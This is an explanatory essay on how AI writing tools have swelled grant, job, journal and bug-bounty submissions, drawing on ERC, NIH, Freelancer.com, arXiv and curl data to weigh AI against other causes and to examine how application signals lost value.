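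Applications were already rising before the change, by 13% and then 22.4% in the two previous calls, according to the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). Another 22.4% rise would account for about 1,080 of the 2,900 additional proposals. The wider window is the likely explanation for most of the other 1,800.

The EU's other calls can serve as a rough comparison group, because their applicants had the same chatbots but, so far, no wider window.

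| Call | Change in 2025 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants (window widened in 2026) | +22% | +60% |
| Marie Curie fellowships | +65% | +27% |
| ERC Advanced Grants (established researchers) | +31% | +4% |
| ERC Consolidator Grants (mid-career) | at least +32% | slightly down |
| ERC Synergy Grants (small groups) | +30% | +34% |

AI systems improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. If they were the main cause of the growth in applications, that growth should have held steady or accelerated, and Wilsdon said in June that early data for 2026 pointed to acceleration. But among these calls, growth slowed sharply in three, held roughly steady in one and rose sharply only where the eligibility rules had changed. This looks more like a shock in 2025 than the steady effect of improving software.

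The ERC's rules on resubmission weaken that inference a little. An applicant who gets the lowest grade in the first round cannot apply to the next two calls, and one who gets the middle grade cannot apply to the next one. A year with many applicants therefore makes many people ineligible the following year, which would slow the growth whatever had caused it.

Changes to those rules cannot explain the Starting Grants jump. On 16 April, *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026) announced longer bans for unsuccessful applicants. After complaints from researchers, the ERC (2026) withdrew them thirteen days later for every grant type in the table except Synergy, so Starting Grant applicants faced the same restrictions as before.

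Bigger budgets did not draw people in either. The ERC's budget for the call fell from €705 million to €594 million, and the Marie Curie budget fell from €404 million to €399 million. The European Commission did add more than €210 million to the Marie Curie programme, but its *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 October, three weeks after the fellowship call had closed. The extra money also covers doctoral networks, in which groups of institutions train PhD students together. It may have contributed to the 20% rise in bids for those networks reported in Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications* (2026).

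A more promising explanation is that more researchers want to move to Europe. Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) credits the whole 2025 rise in Marie Curie applications to "Choose Europe", the EU's campaign to attract scientists. Science|Business says the campaign and the American cuts are the likely cause, but that nobody can check this because the EU does not publish applicants' nationalities.

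The Commission said that about half of the 2025 applicants were based outside the EU, and that applications from there had grown more than in previous calls. If applicants from outside the EU accounted for the entire rise, then about 8,500 people applied from inside the EU in both years. That would have been 82% of the 2024 total, so the share from outside would have risen from 18% to 50% in one year. This is possible but seems unlikely, and the Commission would probably have publicized it. More likely, applications from within the EU also grew, but by less.

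AI and migration also overlap as causes. A biologist in Hanoi may apply partly because Europe is advertising and partly because a chatbot can now turn her draft into fluent English.

American applicants have attracted the most attention. ERC applications from the United States rose by 120% in one round of calls, compared with 17% overall, according to a *Nature* report relayed in Briefly's *US grant applicants surge at prestigious European research agency*. The US increase was probably from a small base. If 3% of applicants had previously come from the United States, their increase would account for about a fifth of the overall growth. Only 21 of the 421 researchers who won Starting Grants in September 2026 planned to move from outside Europe, up from 11 the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists* (2026).

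Tighter budgets elsewhere affect many more researchers than the ones who emigrate. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the number of researchers winning the agency's standard project grant fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH leaders attribute the fall partly to a new policy of paying for several years of a grant at once. National and regional cuts in Europe have also pushed researchers towards the large EU funds. A laboratory that needs one grant must write ten applications on average when the success rate is 10%, and twenty when it is 5%, so cuts at one funder can increase applications at the others.

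AI probably contributed to most of these increases, since it makes applications easier to write. But the evidence that it was the main cause is much weaker for the European programmes than for *Organization Science*, whose editors could at least show that the growth came from submissions with AI-written text. No funder has published a comparable analysis of all its applications, and the ERC says it cannot determine how much of the new material AI wrote.

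### How much AI is in the proposals?

In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), an Australian researcher describes how little work a grant proposal now requires. The researcher gave Prism, a free writing tool from OpenAI, the criteria for a national medical research grant, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of an old proposal that had failed. After two hours and about twenty more prompts, the new application was nearly finished. The researcher had contributed little of substance and found the new version clearer than the original. The researcher believes it could win with some polishing, but no panel has judged it.

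Funders normally keep failed applications secret, which makes it hard to find out how many applicants use language models or whether doing so helps them win grants. For *The Rise of Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large American research universities. Of these, 1,600 had gone to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also used the public summaries of 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded. The data cover 2021 to 2025.

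To estimate AI use, the researchers took summaries from 2021, before chatbots were common, and had one of OpenAI's models rewrite them. This gave them typical word frequencies for human and machine text. They then estimated what mixture of the two best matched each newer summary. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch, about a quarter of the batch was probably rewritten. The real method combines many words, and it gave broadly similar results when the researchers repeated it with other companies' models.

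AI use rose sharply from 2023. Proposal summaries fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with roughly 10–15% of sentences altered by it. This suggests that the typical user had AI help with a proposal rather than write all of it. But the method would give an estimate close to zero if a chatbot supplied the idea and the researcher wrote the summary.

Qian and colleagues next measured how much each summary resembled the projects that the same agency had funded the year before. They used a program that places texts with similar scientific content close together, and ranked the summaries by their distance from the earlier grants. On average, funded projects with high AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked closer to the earlier grants than those with low use (the 25th percentile), by about 5 places in 100 at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. The proposals from the two universities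 showed the same tendency.

The difference seems to lie in the projects themselves rather than in chatbots making everyone's prose sound alike. When the team measured the 2021 summaries again after the model had rewritten them, their distance from earlier grants had barely changed.

This doesn't show that AI made the proposals less original. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) makes that claim, but Qian and colleagues avoid it. They compared each researcher's AI-heavy proposals with the same person's other proposals, so the result can't be explained by less original people using more AI. But researchers may use a chatbot for their more routine projects and write the adventurous ones themselves. Distance from last year's grants is also an imperfect measure of originality, since a new answer to a familiar question would score low.

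At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, a sizeable advantage at an agency where about one investigator in five now succeeds. At the NSF, the researchers found no significant difference. NIH grants with more AI use also led to about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may reward safe, feasible projects of the kind that a chatbot helps to present, though they did not test this. As with originality, the link may not be causal, because researchers might use AI most on the proposals that were already most likely to win.

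In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would no longer accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original work, and limited each researcher to six applications a year. Most of the proposals in the study were written too early to show what difference these rules made.

Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 summaries of grants awarded up to the middle of 2026 for 68 words and phrases that chatbots overuse. After ChatGPT's release, these terms became 52% more frequent at the NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. About 13% of NSF summaries now contain more of these terms than 95% did before the release. Recently, the terms have become less frequent at the NSF and in Britain but have continued to become more frequent at the NIH.

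The fall is probably a poor measure of how many people use AI. Newer models may avoid the telltale words, and applicants who know about them can remove them. Naser also studied only winners. Neither his figures nor those of Qian and colleagues show whether people who use AI submit more proposals, which a funder would need to know to explain why it is receiving more of them.

### Charitable foundations

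Foundations that give money to charities report similar trouble, but few publish counts. In *AI and the future of funding applications*, written for a British research charity that advises funders, Alex Parker says that AI is already increasing the number of applications and encouraging speculative ones, but gives no figures.

Curious Learning, an American charity, has used AI to double the number of grant applications it sends each year, its leader told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *How AI Can Help You Find and Win More Grants*. He estimates that an application normally costs a charity $5,000 to $10,000 in staff time and that AI has cut this by as much as half. These figures match Kuhle's model of research papers, which predicts twice the output at half the cost, but they are one charity's estimate of its own work.

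The GC Gibson Charitable Trust in Wales gives grants of £1,000 to £10,000. In 2025 it closed its online form early after more than 600 charities had applied for what are typically about ten grants. At those odds, an application for even the largest grant is worth only about £170 on average, so a charity may well lose money if it spends two days on the form, but not if it spends ten minutes with a chatbot.

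In 2026 the trust stopped taking online applications, saying that AI had "ruined the process" (Civil Society News, *Funder closes online applications and says AI has ‘ruined the process’*, 2026). It complained that AI had made it "too easy to find us", as well as too easy to write to it. A chatbot can list suitable funders in seconds, and the list might include an obscure Welsh trust that a small charity would once never have heard of. This would increase applications even if every charity still wrote its own. The trust has not said how many applications it received before chatbots, so its account of the cause is hard to check. It now chooses recipients from its trustees' contacts and its records of past applicants, and it tells everyone else on its website not to bother getting in touch.

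## What has happened to job applications, and can employers still learn from them?

Employers receive two to three times as many applications per hire as they did in early 2021, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell hiring software. Ashby, one of these companies, reports about 291 applications per hire among its customers, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, based on 109 million applications (Perry 2026, *Recruiter Productivity*). A chart in the same report starts at 121, which makes the rise 2.4-fold rather than nearly threefold.

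*For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports about 254 applicants for every job advertised on Greenhouse's platform. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) gives a lower figure of 194 applications per hire in the United States. This is odd, because a third of the openings in that report closed without a hire, so the number per hire should be higher than the number per advert. Perhaps some adverts fill several vacancies, or the two counts cover different employers. SmartRecruiters' *Recruiting Benchmarks 2025* (2025) reports only 73 applicants per role across 95 countries.

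These companies have the best data, but they also profit when employers feel overwhelmed. Ashby's report advertises the company's AI-assisted review and fraud detection alongside the charts. The averages also hide large differences between employers and occupations. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Royle that employers in the headlines can get tens of thousands of applications for one role, while a similar but less famous company may get very few. HRTech Edge reports that, according to figures from the recruitment advertising company Joveo, applicant numbers grew up to ninefold in certain occupations between November 2022 and November 2025, while employers in other fields struggled to find anyone.

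Some employers have reported how many applications they received. The Markup, a news site that covers technology, had more than 400 within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer, its product director writes in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026). A Swiss startup stopped accepting applications for a senior programming job after receiving 600 in two days, its hiring manager told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. Employers are more likely to talk about an overwhelming response than an ordinary one, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical vacancy.

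### Fewer jobs or more chatbots?

Applications per hire can rise because people apply more or because employers hire less. In Greenhouse's figures for January to August 2026, applications stayed flat while hires rose by 27.7%. The increase in hiring lowered applications per hire by a fifth, from 249 to 199, without requiring job seekers to use chatbots less.

The same arithmetic worked in the other direction after 2021. Hiring by customers of Gem, another software company, is still 30% below its 2021 level, according to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*. Even with no increase in applications, a fall of that size would have raised applications per hire by 43%. If Ashby's customers cut hiring as much as Gem's did, applications would also have had to grow by about 70% for Ashby's figure to rise from 121 to 291.

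A weak job market can also explain some of that 70%, since people who have lost their jobs apply to many places. Ashby gave this explanation before AI became the usual one. Its *2023 Trends Report* (Codell, 2023) found that weekly applications per job had tripled between January 2021 and April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release. The report attributed the rise to a shortage of openings and to the layoffs that hit 150,000 American technology workers in 2022. In January 2024, the weekly rate was still about three times its 2021 level for business jobs and 2.6 times for technical ones, so it seems to have grown little during the first full year of chatbots.

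The manager of a digital agency told The Pragmatic Engineer that hiring an engineer used to take six months or more, but that the agency could now choose the skills it wanted and hire within weeks. An employer would notice this if capable people were out of work. If the only change were an increase in generated applications, hiring would more likely be slower.

The case that AI contributed to the rise in applications is stronger after 2024. Applications sent through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025. Fortune (2025), citing *The New York Times*, attributes this partly to AI tools. But Ashby's count of applications per hire peaked at 319 at the end of 2024 and has since fallen slightly, although the tools kept improving. Hiring picked up during that time, so the ratio may hide some growth in applications.

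In Galdin and Silbert's sample of coding jobs on the job site Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 afterwards. The number of different applicants grew by 46%, and the average applicant sent 23% more applications, even though the second period was about three months shorter. More of the growth therefore came from additional people than from the same people applying more often. Some of them may have applied because a chatbot could write their proposals, or because of the layoffs.

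The weak job market probably explains most of the rise in applications up to early 2023. AI may well explain much of the later increase, but nobody has separated the two effects.

### Automatic applications and invented candidates

Job seekers can now automate their applications so cheaply that almost any vacancy is worth a try. About $20 buys a tool advertised as applying automatically to every job on Greenhouse, Chait said in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says...* (Royle, 2026).

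Few companies publish counts of automated applications. Breezy HR, which sells hiring software, identified bots behind about 6% of applications for operations jobs, 5% for warehouse jobs and 7% for retail jobs. Breezy can count only the bots it recognises. If its figures are roughly right, though, bots are a nuisance in these departments but cannot have tripled the number of applications.

Some applicants don't exist, or are not who they say they are. Andrew Losowsky, who read all the applications to The Markup, found the same phone numbers and email addresses on applications under different names, which suggests a sybil attack. Asked why they wanted the job, the suspicious applicants gave almost identical four-sentence answers that summarised The Markup's own web page and advert. One claimed to have worked closely with journalists on data dashboards while employed by a trucking company,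 and another claimed to have built The Markup's website.

Losowsky interviewed one candidate whose CV looked suspicious but who had been highly recommended by a former employer Losowsky knew. The man said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt freezing there that day, but the temperature was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky later sent a screenshot to his contact, who replied that this was not the person they had hired and recommended.

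The Markup took its advert off three large job sites after less than a day and looked for candidates through its own outreach. Few suspicious applications arrived after that, and it hired an engineer from what Losowsky calls a stellar shortlist. Genuine applicants who would have found the job only through those sites missed the chance to apply. Scammers also copied the advert, sent job seekers fake technical tests with The Markup's logo, and asked those who completed them for financial information.

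Employers and applicants can also drive each other to automate, in what Chait calls an "AI doom loop". In 2021, 7–8% of applications to Ashby's customers led to an interview, so a job seeker needed to send about 13 to expect one. The rate has since fallen to 4.7% for business jobs and 3.6% for technical ones, which means sending 21 or 28. If everyone responds by applying twice as often and employers interview no more people, the rate halves again and nobody is better off. Employers use software to process the applications, and rejected applicants, who suspect that no human read theirs, send out more.

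Surveys support parts of this story. Nearly half of job seekers told Greenhouse in 2025 that they were applying to more jobs than before, according to Fortune. *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 63% of American applicants have had an interview with an AI system, and that only 21% of recruiters were very confident their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Greenhouse also estimates that employers are not actively trying to fill 18–22% of the jobs they post, which gives applicants another reason to apply widely. But these answers don't establish that automation on one side causes automation on the other, since a shortage of jobs would also lead applicants to send more applications and employers to filter more of them. If automation alone drove the loop, it should have kept growing as the tools improved, but Ashby's figure has fallen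 slightly since 2024, which suggests that more hiring can slow it.

Recruiters have coped better than talk of a doom loop implies. Ashby's customers made 7.3 hires per recruiter in the first quarter of 2026, up from a low of 4.5 in early 2023. They spend longer on interviews than in 2021, with technical jobs now taking 23 hours of interviews per hire instead of 18. Most of that increase came in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it by making written applications less useful. To find out what employers can still learn from an application, researchers need to see what each applicant wrote, whom the employer chose and how well the people hired did the job.

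### What two minutes of writing were worth

Freelancer.com records all three. An employer posts a job, such as fixing a website, and workers reply with a short proposal and a bid, the price they want. Galdin and Silbert analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure tailoring, they had a language model from Meta compare each proposal with the job advert and answer nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general qualities, including relevant experience, correct English and a professional tone. The researchers combined the answers as

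score = (18/28) × (2 × T + G),

where T is the total for the five tailoring questions and G the total for the other four, so the score runs from 0 to 18. If a worker had sent an almost identical proposal for another job, with less than 4% of the text changed, T was set to zero. On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

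Before ChatGPT, the median score was 3.86. A proposal with six of the eight general points and no tailoring would score the same, so a worker who engaged with the job stood out.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated how the score and the bid affected a worker's chance of being chosen, allowing for reputation on the site, country and speed of reply. Each extra point on the score helped as much as lowering the bid by about $9. One standard deviation, a typical gap between proposals, was about 2.8 points and therefore worth about $26, so a worker who bid $150 with the better proposal had the same chance as one who bid $124 with an ordinary one. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of question separately, they found that employers paid more for tailoring, but found no clear evidence that they did so for general quality, such as good English.

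The average worker spent a minute and a half reading the advert and writing the proposal. Workers who spent longer scored higher and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Individual workers also scored higher when they took more time. Tailoring thus worked as a costly signal in Spence's sense, although it took very little time.

A chatbot easily replaces two minutes of work. Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By 2024, one point on the score was worth about $3 instead of $9. The value of one standard deviation fell less, to $14.85, because scores had spread out. The differences between proposals grew, contrary to the common claim that generated applications all look alike, but employers could no longer learn much about the worker from them. Among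 proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. The finding that tailoring no longer predicted completion comes from a small sample of jobs, but the sample is large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one.

### Simulating a market without the signal

Language models changed coding itself as well as applications, so a comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT would mix the two effects. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and removed only the signal. In it, each worker has a cost c, the lowest pay they would accept for the job, and an ability a. The worker chooses a bid b and an effort e to maximise

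P(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e, a),

where P is the chance of winning and C is the burden of the effort, which is lower for abler workers. Employers see the bid, the proposal and the worker's record. They estimate ability from the proposal and the record, then choose the worker who seems the best value, or nobody.

The researchers cannot observe cost or ability, so they infer them from workers' bids and the time workers spend writing. Suppose a worker has a 2% chance of winning, and each extra dollar on the bid lowers that chance by 0.02 percentage points. The most profitable bid is then $100 above cost, so someone who bids $150 must have a cost of about $50. The researchers estimate ability from effort in a similar way. If winning would bring a profit of $100 and another minute of writing would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point, that minute is worth $1. A worker who stops there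 must find the next minute about a $1 burden. Someone who keeps writing for longer at the same rate of return must find writing easier, so the researchers treat that person as more able.

By these estimates, a worker at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more to employers than one at the 20th. The proposal score correlated with ability at 0.55. Reputation, country and speed of reply together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so without proposals employers would have little other information about it.

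For the simulation, Galdin and Silbert assumed that everyone could write a perfectly tailored proposal without effort. Proposals then carry no information, so workers compete on price and their records.

| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth for ability | down 19% |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth | up 14% |
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | from 40.9% to 40.2% |
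| Average wage | down 5% |
| Workers' total gain | down 4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | down 1% |

Able workers lose partly because employers can no longer recognise them and partly because they tend to charge more. Ability and cost have a correlation of 0.19, so when price counts for more, the workers who can afford to bid low are somewhat less able on average. If the best workers had also been the cheapest, employers choosing on price would still have hired them. Workers with both high ability and high costs are hit hardest, and employers hire them 24% less often. Employers are about as well off as before, because they get weaker workers but pay less for them.

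The 19% and 14% depend heavily on how the model defines ability. Someone might spend longer on a proposal because they have few other jobs to apply for, and the model would count that person as able. The link between time spent and five-star ratings suggests that effort did reflect something employers wanted, but the two figures are still less certain than the observed fall in the value of a tailored proposal.

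### What happened when the tool arrived

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) covers the same site over a shorter period, January to September 2023, using 5.8 million applications for more than 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer on 19 April 2023 without advance notice, and only for workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month. The tool wrote a tailored cover letter at the click of a button, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

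The researchers measured tailoring by the words that a letter and the job advert had in common, giving more weight to rare words, so a shared "horizontal scrolling" counts for much more than a shared "website". They estimated the tool's effect on letters with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change. If tailoring rises by five points among workers who get the tool and by two among those who don't, the estimated effect is three points.

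This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Workers with access sent about 19 applications in an active week, compared with two for the others, but the two groups' letters had followed similar trends before the new tools arrived in 2023. A more awkward problem was that OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better general chatbot, five weeks before the launch. Cui and colleagues allowed for GPT-4 affecting the two groups differently, but assumed that its effect had settled within a month.

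Access to the tool raised the tailoring of workers' letters by 0.16 standard deviations. Many people with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect on letters written with it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most, so the letters became a poorer guide to who was willing to make an effort. Workers with access also got about 5% more callbacks, in which an employer contacted them for a private conversation, but this result did not hold up in the researchers' robustness checks.

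To see how employers reacted, Cui and colleagues compared the whole market before and after the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. Before the launch, a letter that scored 0.1 higher for tailoring, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.37 percentage points more likely to get a callback; afterwards, the advantage was 0.18 points. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The comparison has no control group, because every employer on the site faced the new letters, so some of the fall may be due to GPT-4 and other chatbots. However, the drop came in the first month after the launch and lasted.

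Employers also discounted letters that workers had written without the tool. The link between these letters and callbacks weakened by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used another chatbot, but those who wrote their own letters benefited less from the same work. Employers who had already hired someone on the site reacted more strongly than newcomers, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

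Employers turned to workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and reputation, a score that the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. The link between reputation and final offers did not change significantly, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to talk to. It is now harder for newcomers with no reviews to get a callback, even if they write a very good letter.

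Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, wages or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

### Why the two results can both be right

Galdin and Silbert simulate a market that hires less able workers, while Cui and colleagues observe one that seems to carry on as before, but the two papers measure different things. If, to use invented numbers, 30 of every 100 hires used to come from the top fifth of workers and 15 from the bottom fifth, the simulated changes would give about 24 and 17, with workers in the middle making up the rest. The total would still be 100, so counting hires would not reveal the change. In the simulation, the share of jobs filled falls by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to notice in a few months of data. Neither paper measures the ability of the people employers hired after the tool arrived.

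The simulation also assumes a larger change than the one that happened on the site. It removes all information from proposals at once, but in 2023 only about 17% of applications came from the tool, and the link between tailoring and callbacks remained almost half as strong as before. Employers could also rely on workers' reputations. If Galdin and Silbert are right that workers' records are a weak guide to ability, employers who did this could keep filling jobs but would choose less well than before.

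The wage results are harder to reconcile, since a 5% fall should have been visible. Five months may have been too short for workers to notice that good proposals no longer gave them an advantage and lower their bids. In Galdin and Silbert's longer sample, the average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after, almost exactly the simulated change. That could be a coincidence, because the number of applicants per job doubled over the same period, which would have pushed prices down anyway. The share of jobs won by the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, which does not obviously suggest that price matters more, although it is harder to be the lowest of 63 bidders than of 29.

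The steady completion rate fits the simulation least well. If employers had started hiring much weaker workers, more projects should have failed. But small jobs are easy to finish, and a weaker programmer may well manage one with the help of a chatbot. Most likely, the signal lost much of its value and the quality of hiring fell somewhat, though less than in the simulation.

### When AI makes applications more informative

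In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments with employers evaluating job candidates and investors evaluating startup founders. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, evaluators became 4–9% less accurate at telling skilled people from less qualified ones.

This can't be compared directly with the much larger 52% fall on Freelancer.com, because the two percentages measure different things. Accuracy is how often an evaluator gets the answer right, including by luck, so even tossing a coin to choose between two candidates would be right half the time. The 52% is the fall in how much weight employers gave to one feature of a letter, its tailoring. An employer who ignores tailoring can still choose well if something else identifies the good candidates.

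ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when applicants came from countries where English is not the main language. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains this with a model in which the effect depends on whether AI improves experts' applications more than non-experts'. If a skilled engineer and an unskilled one both write poor English, the evaluator may be unable to tell them apart because both letters are hard to follow. With a chatbot, both write clearly, and the skilled engineer has more to say. For a native speaker who knows little about engineering, the chatbot can instead supply the missing technical knowledge.

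The same improvement did not appear on Freelancer.com, even though many of its workers live in India, Pakistan and Egypt. Employers on the site had not been paying extra for good English. They valued evidence that the worker had read the advert, and AI made that evidence much easier to fake.

Even generated letters may show some sign of effort. Workers on Freelancer.com submitted more than three-quarters of the letters from the AI Bid Writer within a minute of clicking the button. Cui and colleagues found that when a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of an offer was about 0.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. Employers were apparently responding to the edited letter or to the worker's fit for the job, since workers may edit longest when a job suits them.

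Employers who hire people for their first job have fewer alternatives to the written application. A freelancer with fifty good reviews doesn't need a convincing letter, but a new graduate has no such record. In Britain, graduates sent more than 1.2 million applications for fewer than 17,000 jobs in 2025, according to Royle. That is over 70 applications for each job, from people whose CVs are often similar.

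## Why are journals and bug bounties swamped, and does the flood feed on itself?

Scientific journals and free software projects find it harder to add reviewers than employers do to pay more recruiters to read applications, because few people can judge a specialist paper or a report of a security flaw, and many of those who do so are unpaid.

### Volunteers at arXiv and the journals

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is of scholarly interest. The archive received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

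The first doubling took eight years and the next took two. At the earlier growth rate of just under 10% a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than it did. Most of the acceleration is recent. Submissions rose only 14.3% in 2025, according to figures that Achim cites, and averaged about 23,700 a month. That timing fits the AI agents of 2026 better than the chatbots of 2023, although a trend line cannot establish a cause. In October 2026 the count rose again, to 42,152, despite a new limit on papers per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

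arXiv complains less about false papers than about papers with little in them. It reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers, and more dense, AI-written ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small share of authors who send in many low-quality papers, in a statement reported by Gault (2026). Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Most of the excess therefore seems to belong with the papers that Bichler and Gopal call valid but unimportant, though arXiv has not published a count of how many are simply wrong.

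*Organization Science* seems to have a similar problem. Its submissions rose by 42%. Gartenberg and colleagues found that its editors rejected heavily AI-written papers more often, but nobody has shown that those papers were false.

Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also rose by 42%, but in a single year, from 21,575 in 2025 to 30,709 in 2026, according to figures collected in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The conference accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 and 7,900 in 2026, so its acceptance rate rose from 24.5% to 25.7%. Weaker authors are therefore not discouraged in the way some people are when more of them compete for a magazine's fixed number of pages.

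Journals were short of reviewers long before ChatGPT. At six ecology and evolution journals, 56% of invitations led to a completed review in 2003 and 37% in 2015. Data from a large submission system, which Achim also cites, show that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor who needed two reviewers therefore had to ask about five people in 2018 and about nine in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, which roughly offset the lower acceptance rate, so reviewers as a group seem to be doing about as many reviews as before.

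### When polished writing became a bad sign

Editors with little time judge partly by how well an author writes. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), whose results Achim summarises, found that this can now mislead them. More sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of later publication for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that journals eventually publish 60% of polished human papers and 40% of plain ones, and that these rates are reversed for AI-assisted papers. An editor who receives equal numbers of human and AI-assisted papers and cannot tell them apart would learn nothing from polish, since half the polished papers and half the plain ones deserve publication. Once most papers are AI-assisted, favouring polished writing does worse than ignoring polish.

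Perhaps authors rely most on a chatbot's elaborate prose when they have little to report. Achim connects the finding with a distinction the economist Glenn Ellison made in 2002, between how important a paper's contribution is and how well it is presented. Ellison explained how journals could come to put more and more weight on presentation, which AI has since made easier. Achim also cites evidence that AI-generated papers can look plausible even when the reasoning from their evidence to their claims fails. A reviewer has to follow the argument to notice this, which takes much longer than judging the style.

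Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated that researchers produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts after adopting language models, depending on the field and the researcher. Some of them may have adopted the tools just when they had more to write up. These gains are too small to explain the growth in arXiv submissions. If every author had started using AI after September 2024 and produced 89% more manuscripts, submissions would still have grown by less than the actual 96%. Either newer tools increase output more, or many of the papers come from additional authors.

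### curl: from invented flaws to real ones

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. So much other software contains it that its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion (*The pressure*, Stenberg, 2026). For years the project ran a bug bounty, an open call that pays outsiders for reports of security flaws.

During 2025 the bounty attracted growing numbers of generated reports, many of them false. Stenberg analysed one in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The report described a faulty function that did not exist, included a made-up record of a debugging session, and warned of a crash that never happened. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said payments gave people "too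 strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the total kept growing. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. His team confirmed 15–16% of them as real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), at least as high a share as in 2024, before generated reports took over. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg put the rate by late May at four to five times that of 2024. With a similar share confirmed, curl was learning of real vulnerabilities about four to five times as fast as two years earlier.

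Better AI models are a more likely main cause of the reports' accuracy and volume than curl's decision to end payments. Ending payments might explain the better quality, but it should also have reduced the number of reports. In an informal poll by Stenberg, more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, and curl's decision could not have changed what people sent to them. People who report flaws without payment may want public credit for finding them, which curl still gives.

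The accurate reports take more work than the false ones did. Stenberg said in his talk that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. In October about ten new reports arrived each day for a while, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026. If each took four hours to assess, one day's reports would require forty hours of expert work. AI adds to the work by writing hundreds of lines where a short explanation would do, as Stenberg complained in *ignore the slop* (2026). But it also helps, because reports now often come with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault.

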